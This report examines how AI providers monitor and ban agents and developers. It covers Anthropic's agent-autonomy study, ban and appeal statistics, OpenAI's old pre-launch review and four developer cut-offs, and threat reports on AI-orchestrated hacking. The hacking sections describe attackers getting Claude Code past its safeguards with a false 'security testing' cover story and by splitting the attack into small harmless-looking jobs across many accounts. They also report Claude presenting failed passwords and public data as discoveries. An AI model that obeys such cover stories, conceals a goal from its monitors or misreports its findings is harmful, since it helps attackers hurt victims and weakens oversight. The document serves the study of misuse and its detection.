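Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes what customers' agents do, using a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API in late 2025 and early 2026.

Claude read each call in context, including the system prompt and the conversation so far, and scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that the action would do little or no harm if it went wrong, and a 10 meant that it could do substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high one meant that it seemed to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores, which it treats as a way to compare actions rather than as precise measurements.

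About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and no other field had more than a few percent.

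These percentages are shares of calls rather than agents, so a coding agent that edits a file 5,000 times counts 5,000 times as much as an agent that makes one payment. 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions that nobody could easily undo.

The 73% figure for calls with a human involved is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand, the "no human involved" labels were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes labeled a call as having a human involved when it didn't. For example, an agent that moderates a forum handles messages from people who aren't supervising it. Anthropic therefore calls its figure an upper bound. It also says that a person may review an action later on the customer's own systems, where Anthropic can't see it, so the bound isn't strict.

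Human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security holes. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may give agents both harder work and more freedom.

The table gives the average scores for some of the groups that stood out.

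| Kind of action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden features that steal API keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Running routine checks on computer systems | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Anthropic believes many of the riskiest calls, including much of the apparent data theft, were security tests. It also can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades took place, since an agent trading with pretend money could send the same requests.

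The trading group is the closest thing in the study to an open-ended maximizing agent. Its low risk score seems reasonable for a single trade, since a $50 purchase can't lose much more than $50. But an agent that makes 200 such trades a day and reinvests the profits could have a much larger effect, which a score for each trade can't measure. The study also doesn't report whether these agents had a profit target or a point at which they would stop. And because the system excluded groups with too few customers, a single firm running a more unusual maximizing agent would not have appeared.

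### The missing thread between requests

Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate API requests into one agent's session, so it could analyze only individual actions. A simple scaffold resends the whole conversation with each request, so a provider could in principle match requests by their overlapping text. But many scaffolds shorten the history, start a new conversation for each job or pass work between several agents, which removes the overlap.

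The company could follow complete sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, because it wrote the scaffold. The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds. Stretches at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. However, experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking each action in advance to watching for problems.

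Anthropic concluded from this that regulators should not require a human to approve every action, because that would slow agents down without necessarily making them safer. This is plausible for coding, where a test can catch a mistake before the code goes live. It is less plausible for an agent that makes payments, and Anthropic warns that its coding results may not carry over to other fields.

Since February, providers have made some progress on linking requests. Software platforms can now create a profile for each of their customers and attach the profile's code to that customer's requests. Anthropic says a profile can represent an end user or a company to which the platform resells Claude. This helps identify who is behind a request, but one customer may run ten agents under the same code. Claude Managed Agents stores complete sessions. The 30-day rule lets classifiers compare requests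 over a longer period, and OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing to spot risks that build up over an agent's task.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't include a figure for how often its system connects an agent's requests correctly. Anthropic's profiles depend on the platform sending the right code, and its session records exist only for customers who choose its scaffold. So these tools work best on customers who aren't trying to hide anything. The problem the study described remains largely unsolved for home-made scaffolds that send their work to several providers.

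### How many accounts Anthropic bans

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. It banned 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), then 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million (Anthropic, July 2026).

The company rounds its figures, so the percentages below are approximate.

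| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

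The 2026 figure works out to about 63,000 bans a day. No team of investigators could study that many accounts closely, so software must have made, or nearly made, most of these decisions.

The nearly eightfold increase, which Anthropic doesn't explain, doesn't show that people misused Claude eight times as much. Claude may have had many more users, or one spammer may have opened thousands of accounts. The grounds for a ban may also have changed. The two 2025 reports mention only violations of the usage policy, while the 2026 reports add breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions.

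Most people who lose an account never appeal, so the last column of the table can't be read as the rate of wrongful bans. Some know why they were banned. Others may think an appeal isn't worth the trouble, or may open an account with another provider. If every unappealed ban was correct, and Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, then 0.37% of the bans in early 2026 were wrong. If unappealed bans were instead wrong as often as appealed ones, the rate would be 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts.

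Even that range isn't a firm limit. Anthropic judges the appeals against its own decisions and may reject some good ones. It may also give a second chance to some accounts it was right to ban. Some appeals will still have been pending when the period ended, and some reversals may concern bans from the previous six months.

The success rate of appeals more than tripled in 2026. The newer bans may have been less accurate, but it is equally possible that reviewers became more lenient, or that the bans affected more real people and fewer spam accounts.

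None of these totals separates API customers from Claude app users, and none gives a separate figure for agents. Anthropic has separately counted 832 accounts it banned for hacking, but it has no such figure for agents as a group. Its more detailed report under the EU's Digital Services Act covers only certain features of the app. The public record therefore doesn't show how many of the millions of bans stopped an agent.

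### When a whole company loses access

Belo, a financial technology company in Argentina, lost more than 60 Claude accounts at once in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic mentioned a violation of its usage policy in its email but didn't say which rule Belo had broken or how. The only way to appeal was a Google Form. Patricio Molina, one of Belo's executives, complained on X, and the company got its accounts back after about 15 hours.

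Anthropic told Belo that the detection had been a false positive and apologized briefly, according to Index.vn's *Argentine fintech Belo suffers disruption*. It is unclear whether the appeal or the publicity got the accounts restored, and a customer without Molina's audience might have waited longer.

Another group of complaints came in October 2026 from people who had shown Anthropic a Russian identity document. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected reports from Reddit, X and Telegram of bans that followed the identity check. One person affected was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic said it uses the checks for security and compliance, but did not address the individual complaints or confirm that nationality was the reason. If it was, the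 bans did not result from how these people had used Claude.

The complaint that matters most for agents is anonymous and unconfirmed. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* (alpinisme), an employee of an agricultural technology company wrote that about 70 colleagues found their accounts suspended one Monday in April. Index.vn's *Anthropic suspends all 110 company accounts without warning* appears to describe the same company but gives a higher number. The employee wondered whether conversations about fertilizer had set off a classifier. A day and a half later, Anthropic had not replied.

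The company also had a separate API account with the same administrators. Its API keys still worked, and Anthropic sent a bill to renew it, but the administrators could no longer see its usage or spending because the ban covered their email addresses. If these claims are accurate, any agent the company had on the API would have kept running, but the administrators could not have checked what it was doing through Anthropic's dashboard.

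## Developers OpenAI refused or cut off, 2020–2025

OpenAI opened its API in June 2020 as a private beta for GPT-3, a model that continues whatever text it receives. Every application had to pass a "production review" before it could go live, until OpenAI dropped this requirement in the autumn of 2022 and turned to monitoring customers after launch.

OpenAI cut off the developers of Project December, a chatbot service that launched while the review was in force, and of three later projects: a bot that imitated a presidential candidate, a voice-controlled rifle and a talking teddy bear.

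### What a GPT-3 developer had to submit

The review applied to any application that served the model's outputs to more than five people. Packt's *Going live*, a 2021 guide for developers, explains that colleagues counted towards the five, so even a small private test could need approval. A developer who launched without approval could lose their API key immediately and without warning, and OpenAI might block the account permanently.

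Developers applied through a web form, which OpenAI called the Pre-Launch Review Request. They gave their contact details and a LinkedIn profile, described the product in at most five lines, and chose its main use. They also had to state how much text a user could enter, how much the model could return, who the customers would be, and what would prevent misuse.

OpenAI also asked for a video of up to two minutes per feature. It had to show the application handling several inputs, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate. For example, the maker of a cooking assistant might show it responding to a question about risotto and then to one about explosives.

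OpenAI typically replied to pre-launch review requests within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal. Developers only had to include a few example prompts. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, jkane asked how much technical detail to give, and an OpenAI employee answered that a high-level summary should be fine. The employee added that the review was mainly about safety and that OpenAI tried to explain its refusals so that developers could change the product and win approval.

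### Open-ended output and human involvement

OpenAI's reviewers considered whether the company supported the proposed use, how risky it was, who the users would be and how the developer would deal with misuse. They also considered how open-ended the application was, by which OpenAI meant how easily people could use it to generate large amounts of text from any prompt they liked.

OpenAI's use of "open-ended" here describes the text and has little to do with the agent's goal. A bot that chats about anything for ten minutes and then stops is open-ended in this sense, but it isn't an open-ended maximizing agent. An agent told to earn as much as possible from phone cases might write only short, narrow product descriptions, which aren't open-ended in OpenAI's sense.

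A developer could make an application safer in several ways, such as keeping a human in the loop, restricting who could use it, filtering its outputs or confining it to one topic. In a later post, OpenAI wrote that developers had to add safeguards before launch, such as rate limits, checks on who the users were, and a human in the loop. A developer could therefore win approval without human review.

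OpenAI's use-case guidelines gave developers a rough idea of which applications it would allow. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes three categories: uses OpenAI considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage; uses it disallowed, such as spam; and uses it judged case by case, such as social media posts. Tingiris (2021), in *Exploring GPT-3*, warned developers that only the review could settle whether OpenAI would allow an application. The book's sample application answered questions only from a file its developer had written, which put it among the "Almost-always approvable" uses.

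OpenAI was much warier of chatbots. It would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions, according to Shevlane, but it wanted to keep developers from building one that would talk about anything. According to a reply in another forum thread, *Is it allowed if I use the API*, OpenAI was concerned that people might become attached to the bot, misuse it, or rely on it for medical or legal advice. Harish learned from a reply in *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?* that developers also could not mislead users into thinking a human had written the bot's answers.

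Some of the rules would have prohibited many of today's agents. A developer quoted two of them in *Questions on Usage Guidelines*. The first barred an application's users from writing their own prompts. The second was "Do not permit automated execution of model-generated code." A coding agent that writes a program, runs it and fixes the errors would break the second rule.

OpenAI's documentation also warned that a system becomes safety-critical if it connects the API to physical equipment that could cause harm, according to a passage in the thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*. The developer who started the thread complained that OpenAI had changed its chatbot rules halfway through the project and that the product no longer qualified.

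### How the review ended

OpenAI loosened the system in stages. In November 2021, it removed the waitlist, so developers in supported countries could sign up and experiment immediately (OpenAI, 2021). They still needed approval to launch. According to the changelog on its policy page, OpenAI simplified its rules for copywriting and article writing in January 2022 and reorganized the guidelines by type of application that June.

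OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had initially worried most about political disinformation, but it also found people promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. It had capped the length of outputs because it feared long fake articles, but a pilot study later showed that such caps had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had acted more slowly against some misuse because it had no clear policy on it.

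Reviews before launch can miss unexpected problems, since reviewers mostly look for the ones they expect. OpenAI wrote that it had removed the waitlist after growing more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. It didn't present the difficulty of anticipating problems as a reason to end the review.

On October 25, 2022, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for an answer before launching. They could launch as soon as they had submitted a new registration form with a description of about two sentences and a rough video, provided that they followed the policies and sent a code identifying each end user. On November 9, OpenAI ended registration too. According to the company's explanation, which a user copied into *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, the change would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for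 developers".

The second half of that explanation is clearly true, but the first half is hard to check because applications that reviewers reject produce no misuse to count.

Developers had mixed feelings about the new review process. One participant in *New Open AI App Review Process* recalled long delays under the old system, although OpenAI had advertised a two-day reply. Another worried about spending months on a product and learning only after launch that they had misunderstood the rules. The old review had given developers an answer before they spent money on marketing and acquiring customers.

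Three weeks after registration ended, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which would talk about almost anything.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), an early form of today's monitoring replaced the review. It used classifiers, human reviewers who checked the classifiers' work, and penalties for repeated violations. OpenAI also investigated unusual patterns in API traffic to find new kinds of abuse.

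### Project December

Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer in California, released Project December in the summer of 2020. According to *The Jessica Simulation*, a San Francisco Chronicle feature, users paid $5 for credits to spend on conversations with a chatbot. They could pick a ready-made character, such as the friendly Samantha, or create one by writing a short description and a sample of how it might talk. The conversation ended when its credits ran out, and the service wiped the bot's memory.

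In September 2020 Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian writer, used the chatbot service Project December to imitate his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died eight years earlier. He gave the service some of her old messages and a paragraph about her, and his first conversation with the chatbot lasted ten hours.

Rohrer wasn't supposed to have access to GPT-3, but one of his Twitter followers had sent him a login for the private beta. He used it to run Project December, a public service that would play any character a user described, which was almost exactly what OpenAI's reviewers were trying to keep off the market. The review could only stop people who applied for it or whom OpenAI caught without approval, and Project December ran for about a year.

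The Chronicle published its feature in July 2021, and other outlets retold the story, including Newshub in *Man creates $5 AI bot to chat with dead fiancee* (2021). According to The Register, a technology news site, Rohrer then contacted OpenAI because he had many new users and wanted a larger quota. If so, OpenAI's monitoring did not prompt the contact.

OpenAI asked Rohrer to either dilute his chatbot project to prevent misuse or shut it down, Futurism reported. According to NDTV, the company also wanted him to install an automated monitoring tool, but he refused. On September 1, Rohrer posted that he had received the "death sentence" for the chatbot, Samantha, by email, and called the people at OpenAI unimaginative and uncurious. A columnist at The Next Web (2021) sided with OpenAI and dismissed the chatbot as snake oil.

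OpenAI had a reasonable case for wanting some monitoring. Barbeau's use of the service was sympathetic enough, but the reported dispute was about what the service could do, and a tool that can imitate a dead fiancée from a few messages can also imitate a living person without their consent.

When OpenAI cut Rohrer off, he lost only the better of Project December's two models. The other was GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model that anyone could download. Rohrer ran it on servers he rented from Amazon, so OpenAI could not shut it off.

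### Dean.Bot

In January 2024, voters could talk on a website with a bot imitating Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging President Joe Biden for the Democratic nomination. Silicon Valley entrepreneurs Matt Krisiloff and Jed Somers had founded a political action committee to support Phillips before the New Hampshire primary on January 23. The committee hired Delphi, a startup that makes AI "clones" of people, to build the bot on OpenAI's technology. NY1 (2024) reports that it conversed in real time and carried a disclaimer that it was an AI tool.

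OpenAI removed Delphi's account. In a statement to Reuters, which Rappler published, OpenAI accused the developer of "knowingly violating" its bans on political campaigning and on impersonating someone without consent. Delphi's co-founder Dara Ladjevardian told The Washington Post that the company had "incorrectly" believed the terms allowed a committee supporting Phillips to create a clone of him, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI Bans Developer Over Bot Mimicking Presidential Candidate*.

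Delphi's mistake is easier to understand for the rule on simulating people than for the rule on campaigning. The policy that OpenAI adopted in 2023 let a product simulate a person without their consent if the developer clearly labeled it "simulated" or "parody". The bot's label instead identified it as AI. OpenAI then reorganized its policy on January 10, 2024 (Bai, 2024, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*), only days before the bot appeared. But OpenAI had already added campaign material to its list of forbidden content in November 2021, and a bot speaking as a candidate on a political committee's website almost certainly counted as campaign material.

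The bot had been running for only a few days when OpenAI suspended its developer on Friday, January 19, according to GZERO Media. The Washington Post reported the ban the next day.

The Post had already been writing about the committee. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips* states that OpenAI banned Delphi in response to a Post story about it. The quoted part of OpenAI's statement explains which rules Delphi broke but not how OpenAI learned of the violations.

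SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI suspends startup that used GPT-4 model to impersonate presidential candidate* (2024) described the suspension as OpenAI's first action against a developer for misuse. That can't be right, because OpenAI had already acted against Project December and stopped hundreds of actors by 2022. Fox Business' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Democrat presidential candidate Dean Phillips* claimed only that it was the first such action over a political campaign.

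The committee wanted the bot, but the account belonged to Delphi, so Delphi lost access. Any other clone Delphi was running on that account would also have lost its model.

### A voice-controlled rifle

An engineer who calls himself STS 3D online started posting videos of a motorized swivel chair in August 2024. By November he had made the same mechanism into a sentry gun that could turn to any angle and fire, though his videos showed only blanks and simulated lasers. Kowatek's *Viral ChatGPT-powered sentry gun gets shut down by OpenAI* gives this history and reports that the gun drew wide attention in early January 2025, when he showed it obeying spoken commands.

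The developer of an AI-powered gun turret used OpenAI's Realtime API, which lets developers build products that people can talk to. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* describes a video in which he says they are under attack from the front left and front right and tells ChatGPT to respond. The rifle beside him then turns and fires towards the walls.

OpenAI cut off API access for a developer who had linked ChatGPT to a weapons system. According to ZME Science, it cited its rule against using its services to harm people, including by developing or using weapons. OpenAI had dropped a broader ban on military uses a year earlier and had its own military contracts by then, but The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks developer who linked ChatGPT to weapons system* notes that it still strictly prohibited connecting its models to weapons.

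This is the only one of the four cases in which OpenAI publicly claimed to have found the violation itself. Tangermann's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* quotes OpenAI's statement to Futurism, "We proactively identified this violation of our policies." Slashdot's piece of the same title (2025) reproduces the rest of the sentence, in which OpenAI adds that it had told the developer to stop before receiving Futurism's inquiry.

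OpenAI's statement that it "proactively identified" the account doesn't establish whether it acted before the video spread, because it doesn't say when OpenAI first noticed the account. The phrase could also describe an employee who saw the rifle on social media and looked up the account before a journalist called. ZME Science places the cut-off after the videos had gained traction, and this can be true even if OpenAI's statement is accurate.

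OpenAI's software may have been able to detect the project from the spoken commands, which passed through OpenAI's model. In one, he said he was under attack from two sides, an unusual thing to tell a voice assistant. But Futurism noted that nobody outside the project knew exactly how STS 3D had connected the model to the gun. A classifier could easily have detected a tool called "fire_rifle", but one called "set_motor_angle" would have looked like part of an ordinary hobby robotics project.

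### FoloToy's talking bear

FoloToy sold Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to talk with children. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested the bear along with other AI toys and published the results on November 13, 2025. Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches, and how to light a match. In longer conversations, it also discussed sexual fetishes in some detail.

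FoloToy stopped selling the bear and announced a safety audit. Within days, OpenAI confirmed to PIRG that it had suspended the developer for violating its policies. The confirmation didn't name a rule, but the conduct fits the ban on exposing minors to age-inappropriate content, which is still part of OpenAI's policy. FoloToy resumed sales before the end of the month, after what it described as a week of review and testing.

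The company doesn't seem to have intended its bear to behave this way, but the bear did so when a child kept talking. OpenAI's policy makes no exception for unintended behavior.

OpenAI probably had much of the evidence before PIRG did. Its model wrote everything the bear said, so a classifier could have scored the answers about matches and fetishes as the model produced them. But an adult may ask GPT-4o about either subject without breaking any rule, and the answers were a violation because of the listener's age. A classifier could learn that age only from the system prompt, the child's way of talking or a record of what the customer sells.

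### Which came first, the publicity or the ban

| Product | In public from | Wide publicity | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project December | Summer 2020 | July 2021 | About September 1, 2021 |
| Dean.Bot | Mid-January 2024 | The same week | January 19, 2024 |
| Voice-controlled rifle | November 2024, with voice control shown by January 2025 | Early January 2025 | By January 9, 2025 |
| FoloToy's bear | Before November 2025 | November 13, 2025 | Within days |

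OpenAI clearly acted after the publicity in the cases of Project December and the bear, and probably did so with Dean.Bot, if IBTimes UK has the order right. The rifle case is uncertain, because OpenAI says it acted before one journalist contacted it but hasn't said it acted before the video. There is no good evidence in any of the four cases that OpenAI acted before the product had attracted attention.

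These four cases show that a product can openly break the rules for days, or even a year, but they can't show how often OpenAI's monitoring catches such products before the press notices them. The four are known because the press covered them, while a developer whom OpenAI quietly stops after two days gets no such coverage. Nearly all of the hundreds of actors it had stopped by March 2022 are anonymous.

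They do suggest where monitoring is weak. Dean.Bot may never have produced a sentence that a classifier would flag, since a polite answer about a candidate's health policy could also come from a student's civics project. The bot violated the policy because of who had commissioned it and why. A reviewer could have learned this from the five-line description, and if Delphi had misread the terms, a refusal would have corrected the mistake before the bot reached any voters.

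But that assumes Delphi would have submitted the candidate's clone separately. If OpenAI had already approved Delphi's general cloning service, it might never have seen a form naming Phillips. The review depended heavily on how customers described their products and whether they resubmitted them after making changes.

The review might not have caught the worst behavior of FoloToy's bear either. A reviewer would have seen that the company was selling to children and could have demanded stronger filters. But the sexual material came up in longer conversations, and the developer chose what to film and had only two minutes for each feature.

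Shevlane described a way to combine product review with monitoring. A developer of a mathematics chatbot could give GPT-3 several sample questions and answers, including one in which the bot declines to name a presidential candidate because it only does mathematics. GPT-3 would then answer the user's question in the same pattern. Since OpenAI could see these prompts, it could in theory check the traffic against the product description recorded in the review and notice if the developer later made the bot broader than promised. When registration ended, OpenAI still had the traffic but stopped collecting that description from every developer.

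Reviewing developers' applications in advance took considerable staff time. In November 2021, OpenAI had tens of thousands of developers on its platform. If 20,000 of them had each submitted one application, and a reviewer had spent half an hour on each, the work would have taken 10,000 hours, or roughly a year for five full-time employees. A large company can pay for that, but every new feature or later change to a product adds to the work. OpenAI still reviews some software in advance. Under its *Plugin guidelines*, developers must submit a plugin for approval before it can appear in ChatGPT's own directory.

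The old review would probably have missed the rifle, because OpenAI required approval only for applications that served outputs to more than five people, and STS 3D appears to have built the rifle for himself. The same threshold would have exempted an agent that ran in the background for its owner alone, such as one that traded cryptocurrency in the owner's account. An agent that emailed six suppliers might have needed approval, depending on whether OpenAI counted the suppliers as people the application served.

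## Autonomous hacking operations and the published threat reports, 2025–2026

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024, and Anthropic since March 2025. These reports are the main public evidence on agents built for crime, because criminals don't complain to journalists when a provider closes their accounts.

### What goes into a threat report

A threat report is a set of case studies, which usually describe who was probably behind a group of accounts, what they asked the model to do, how much they achieved and how the provider responded. For example, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to people in China. One cluster posed as Americans who blamed data centers for their electricity bills. OpenAI banned the accounts and put the campaign's impact in the lowest category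 of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far propaganda spreads beyond where it started.

OpenAI's threat reports mostly cover propaganda, scams and hacking. In *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), OpenAI reported disrupting more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since January of that year. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) has ten cases, including deceptive job applications and a scam that probably operated from Cambodia. Some of the 2026 reports are narrower. In August, OpenAI described Russian accounts that promoted a dubious think tank (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, 2026). On October 8, it described Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026).

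The Russians in the October case had set up a fake research center in Latin America. Much of what it published was original work by local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. OpenAI often describes AI in a supporting role like this. Its October 2025 report described criminals who used AI to make their existing work more efficient instead of building new operations around it. In February 2026, OpenAI added that they typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models.

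Anthropic has written more about agents that carried out most of an operation themselves. The two companies may attract different criminals, or they may choose different cases to publish.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, weapons work and distillation. Anthropic warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. They are therefore not a basis for estimating how common autonomous hacking is, and they exclude any operation that Anthropic didn't detect.

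Both companies also have a stake in how readers understand their cases. OpenAI needs the data centers that the Chinese accounts were criticizing. An Anthropic witness used a hacking case to argue in Congress for limits on chip exports to China, a policy the company already supported. Outsiders can rarely check the details of these cases, though the companies' interests are no reason to think they invented anything.

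### An extortion business run through Claude Code

Anthropic gives each group of attackers a number with the prefix GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". The main case in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) is GTG-2002, a criminal who stole data from organizations and threatened to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organizations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

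The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into networks and decide which data to take. Claude then studied the victims' finances to work out how much they could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

Claude Code can read a file of standing instructions in every session, and the criminal used this file to give it preferred methods of attack and a cover story about authorized security testing. Anthropic published a simulated version of the criminal's requests, which includes an instruction to move on to the next victim once the current one was finished. If the real instructions were similar, the job had no end point, which would make GTG-2002 the closest thing in these reports to an open-ended maximizing agent, although Anthropic later wrote that humans were still directing the operation.

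Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this type of activity. The company didn't say how long the criminal had been active before it noticed.

### GTG-1002: what the agent did and what people decided

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known case. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code to target about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

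The attackers built a scaffold around Claude Code. After a person entered a target, the scaffold divided the attack into small jobs for separate copies of Claude. One copy might test whether a password worked while another sorted the contents of a database. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the scaffold kept track of the whole attack. The attackers also told Claude that it was helping a security firm test its clients' defenses.

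The phone-case programmer could use the same trick to hide a profit goal from the provider. GTG-1002 used it to hide espionage, and it worked, at least for a while.

Claude mapped the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It also kept detailed notes, so the attackers could resume an operation days later without reconstructing what had happened.

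People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In a shorter announcement with the same title, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. A person with authority therefore approved the most important steps before they took effect, which is human review in the ordinary sense, but it did not protect the victims because the reviewer was a spy.

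Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of its requests. The percentage depends heavily on what one counts. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent two to six hours taking data from a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes on review. Comparing the shortest times with each other and the longest with each other, people supplied only 3% to 5% of the hours in these examples, but they made nearly all the major decisions.

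Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results.

### How Anthropic noticed, and what the bans achieved

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, told Congress that December that Anthropic had noticed it within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). The company was running several detection systems, including hacking classifiers and rules that search for known suspicious patterns. One of these systems prompted staff to investigate immediately, but Graham's statement doesn't identify which.

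The attackers had made detection harder by spreading the work across many accounts and hiding their connections behind a network they controlled. Over the next ten days, Anthropic's investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organizations, and worked with the authorities. Anthropic's report doesn't include the number of accounts.

The investigators attributed the campaign to China partly because of its targets and the network the attackers used. The attackers also worked Chinese business hours, took lunch breaks and stopped for Chinese national holidays.

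Two weeks is a long time when the agent could find and exploit a weakness in an afternoon. Because the bans came gradually, some accounts may have stayed open for up to 24 days after the first confirmed attack. The delay could have been longer if there were earlier attacks that investigators can't confirm.

The bans also couldn't remove the attackers from networks they had already entered. Anthropic found signs that the attackers had handed their access to other teams, who could have continued without Claude. Anthropic's warning probably mattered more to those victims than the bans did.

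### What outside researchers doubted

Several security researchers thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Daniel Card called the announcement a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, couldn't believe that attackers got such good cooperation from models that often refuse everyone else.

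Academics in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* were more measured. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90% figure because people supervised the critical decisions and had to correct Claude's errors. She thought existing automation tools could have achieved similar efficiency. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought much of the account was plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but was alarmed that the AI had largely coordinated them.

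Most of these doubts concern the agent's independence, and Anthropic itself had disclosed the human decisions and the invented passwords. Tentler's doubt goes further, but the cover story and the small jobs are a reasonable answer to it, because they made most of what Claude received look like routine security work.

Outsiders could test very little of the report. Anthropic shared technical traces of the attack, such as network addresses, with partners but left them out of the published report. It published such traces for several of the hacking cases in September 2026, which is an improvement.

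### The study of 832 banned accounts

In June 2026, Anthropic published a broader study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which examined 832 accounts the company had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated systems and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers chose them because Anthropic had enough detail to map each one's activity onto MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of hacking techniques.

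The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines how threatening the person appeared to be, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. They added these parts because multiplying them could give a score of zero to someone who built working malware but had no known victim. The score measures how much attention a case deserves and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

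In the first six months, about 33.5% of the accounts scored medium risk or higher. In the second six months, 56.1% did.

About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, but that figure doesn't measure how many ran autonomous attacks. Accounts most often used Claude to prepare for attacks, and 560 of the 832 had it help write malware. Only 54 used it to move between systems inside a victim's network, and those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. People who used only the chat window, only the API or only agentic coding tools had similar risk scores.

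The number of hacking techniques was also a poor guide to risk. The median account used 16. Anthropic's summary of the study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), reports that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. GTG-1002 used 30 and received the maximum risk score of 100, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

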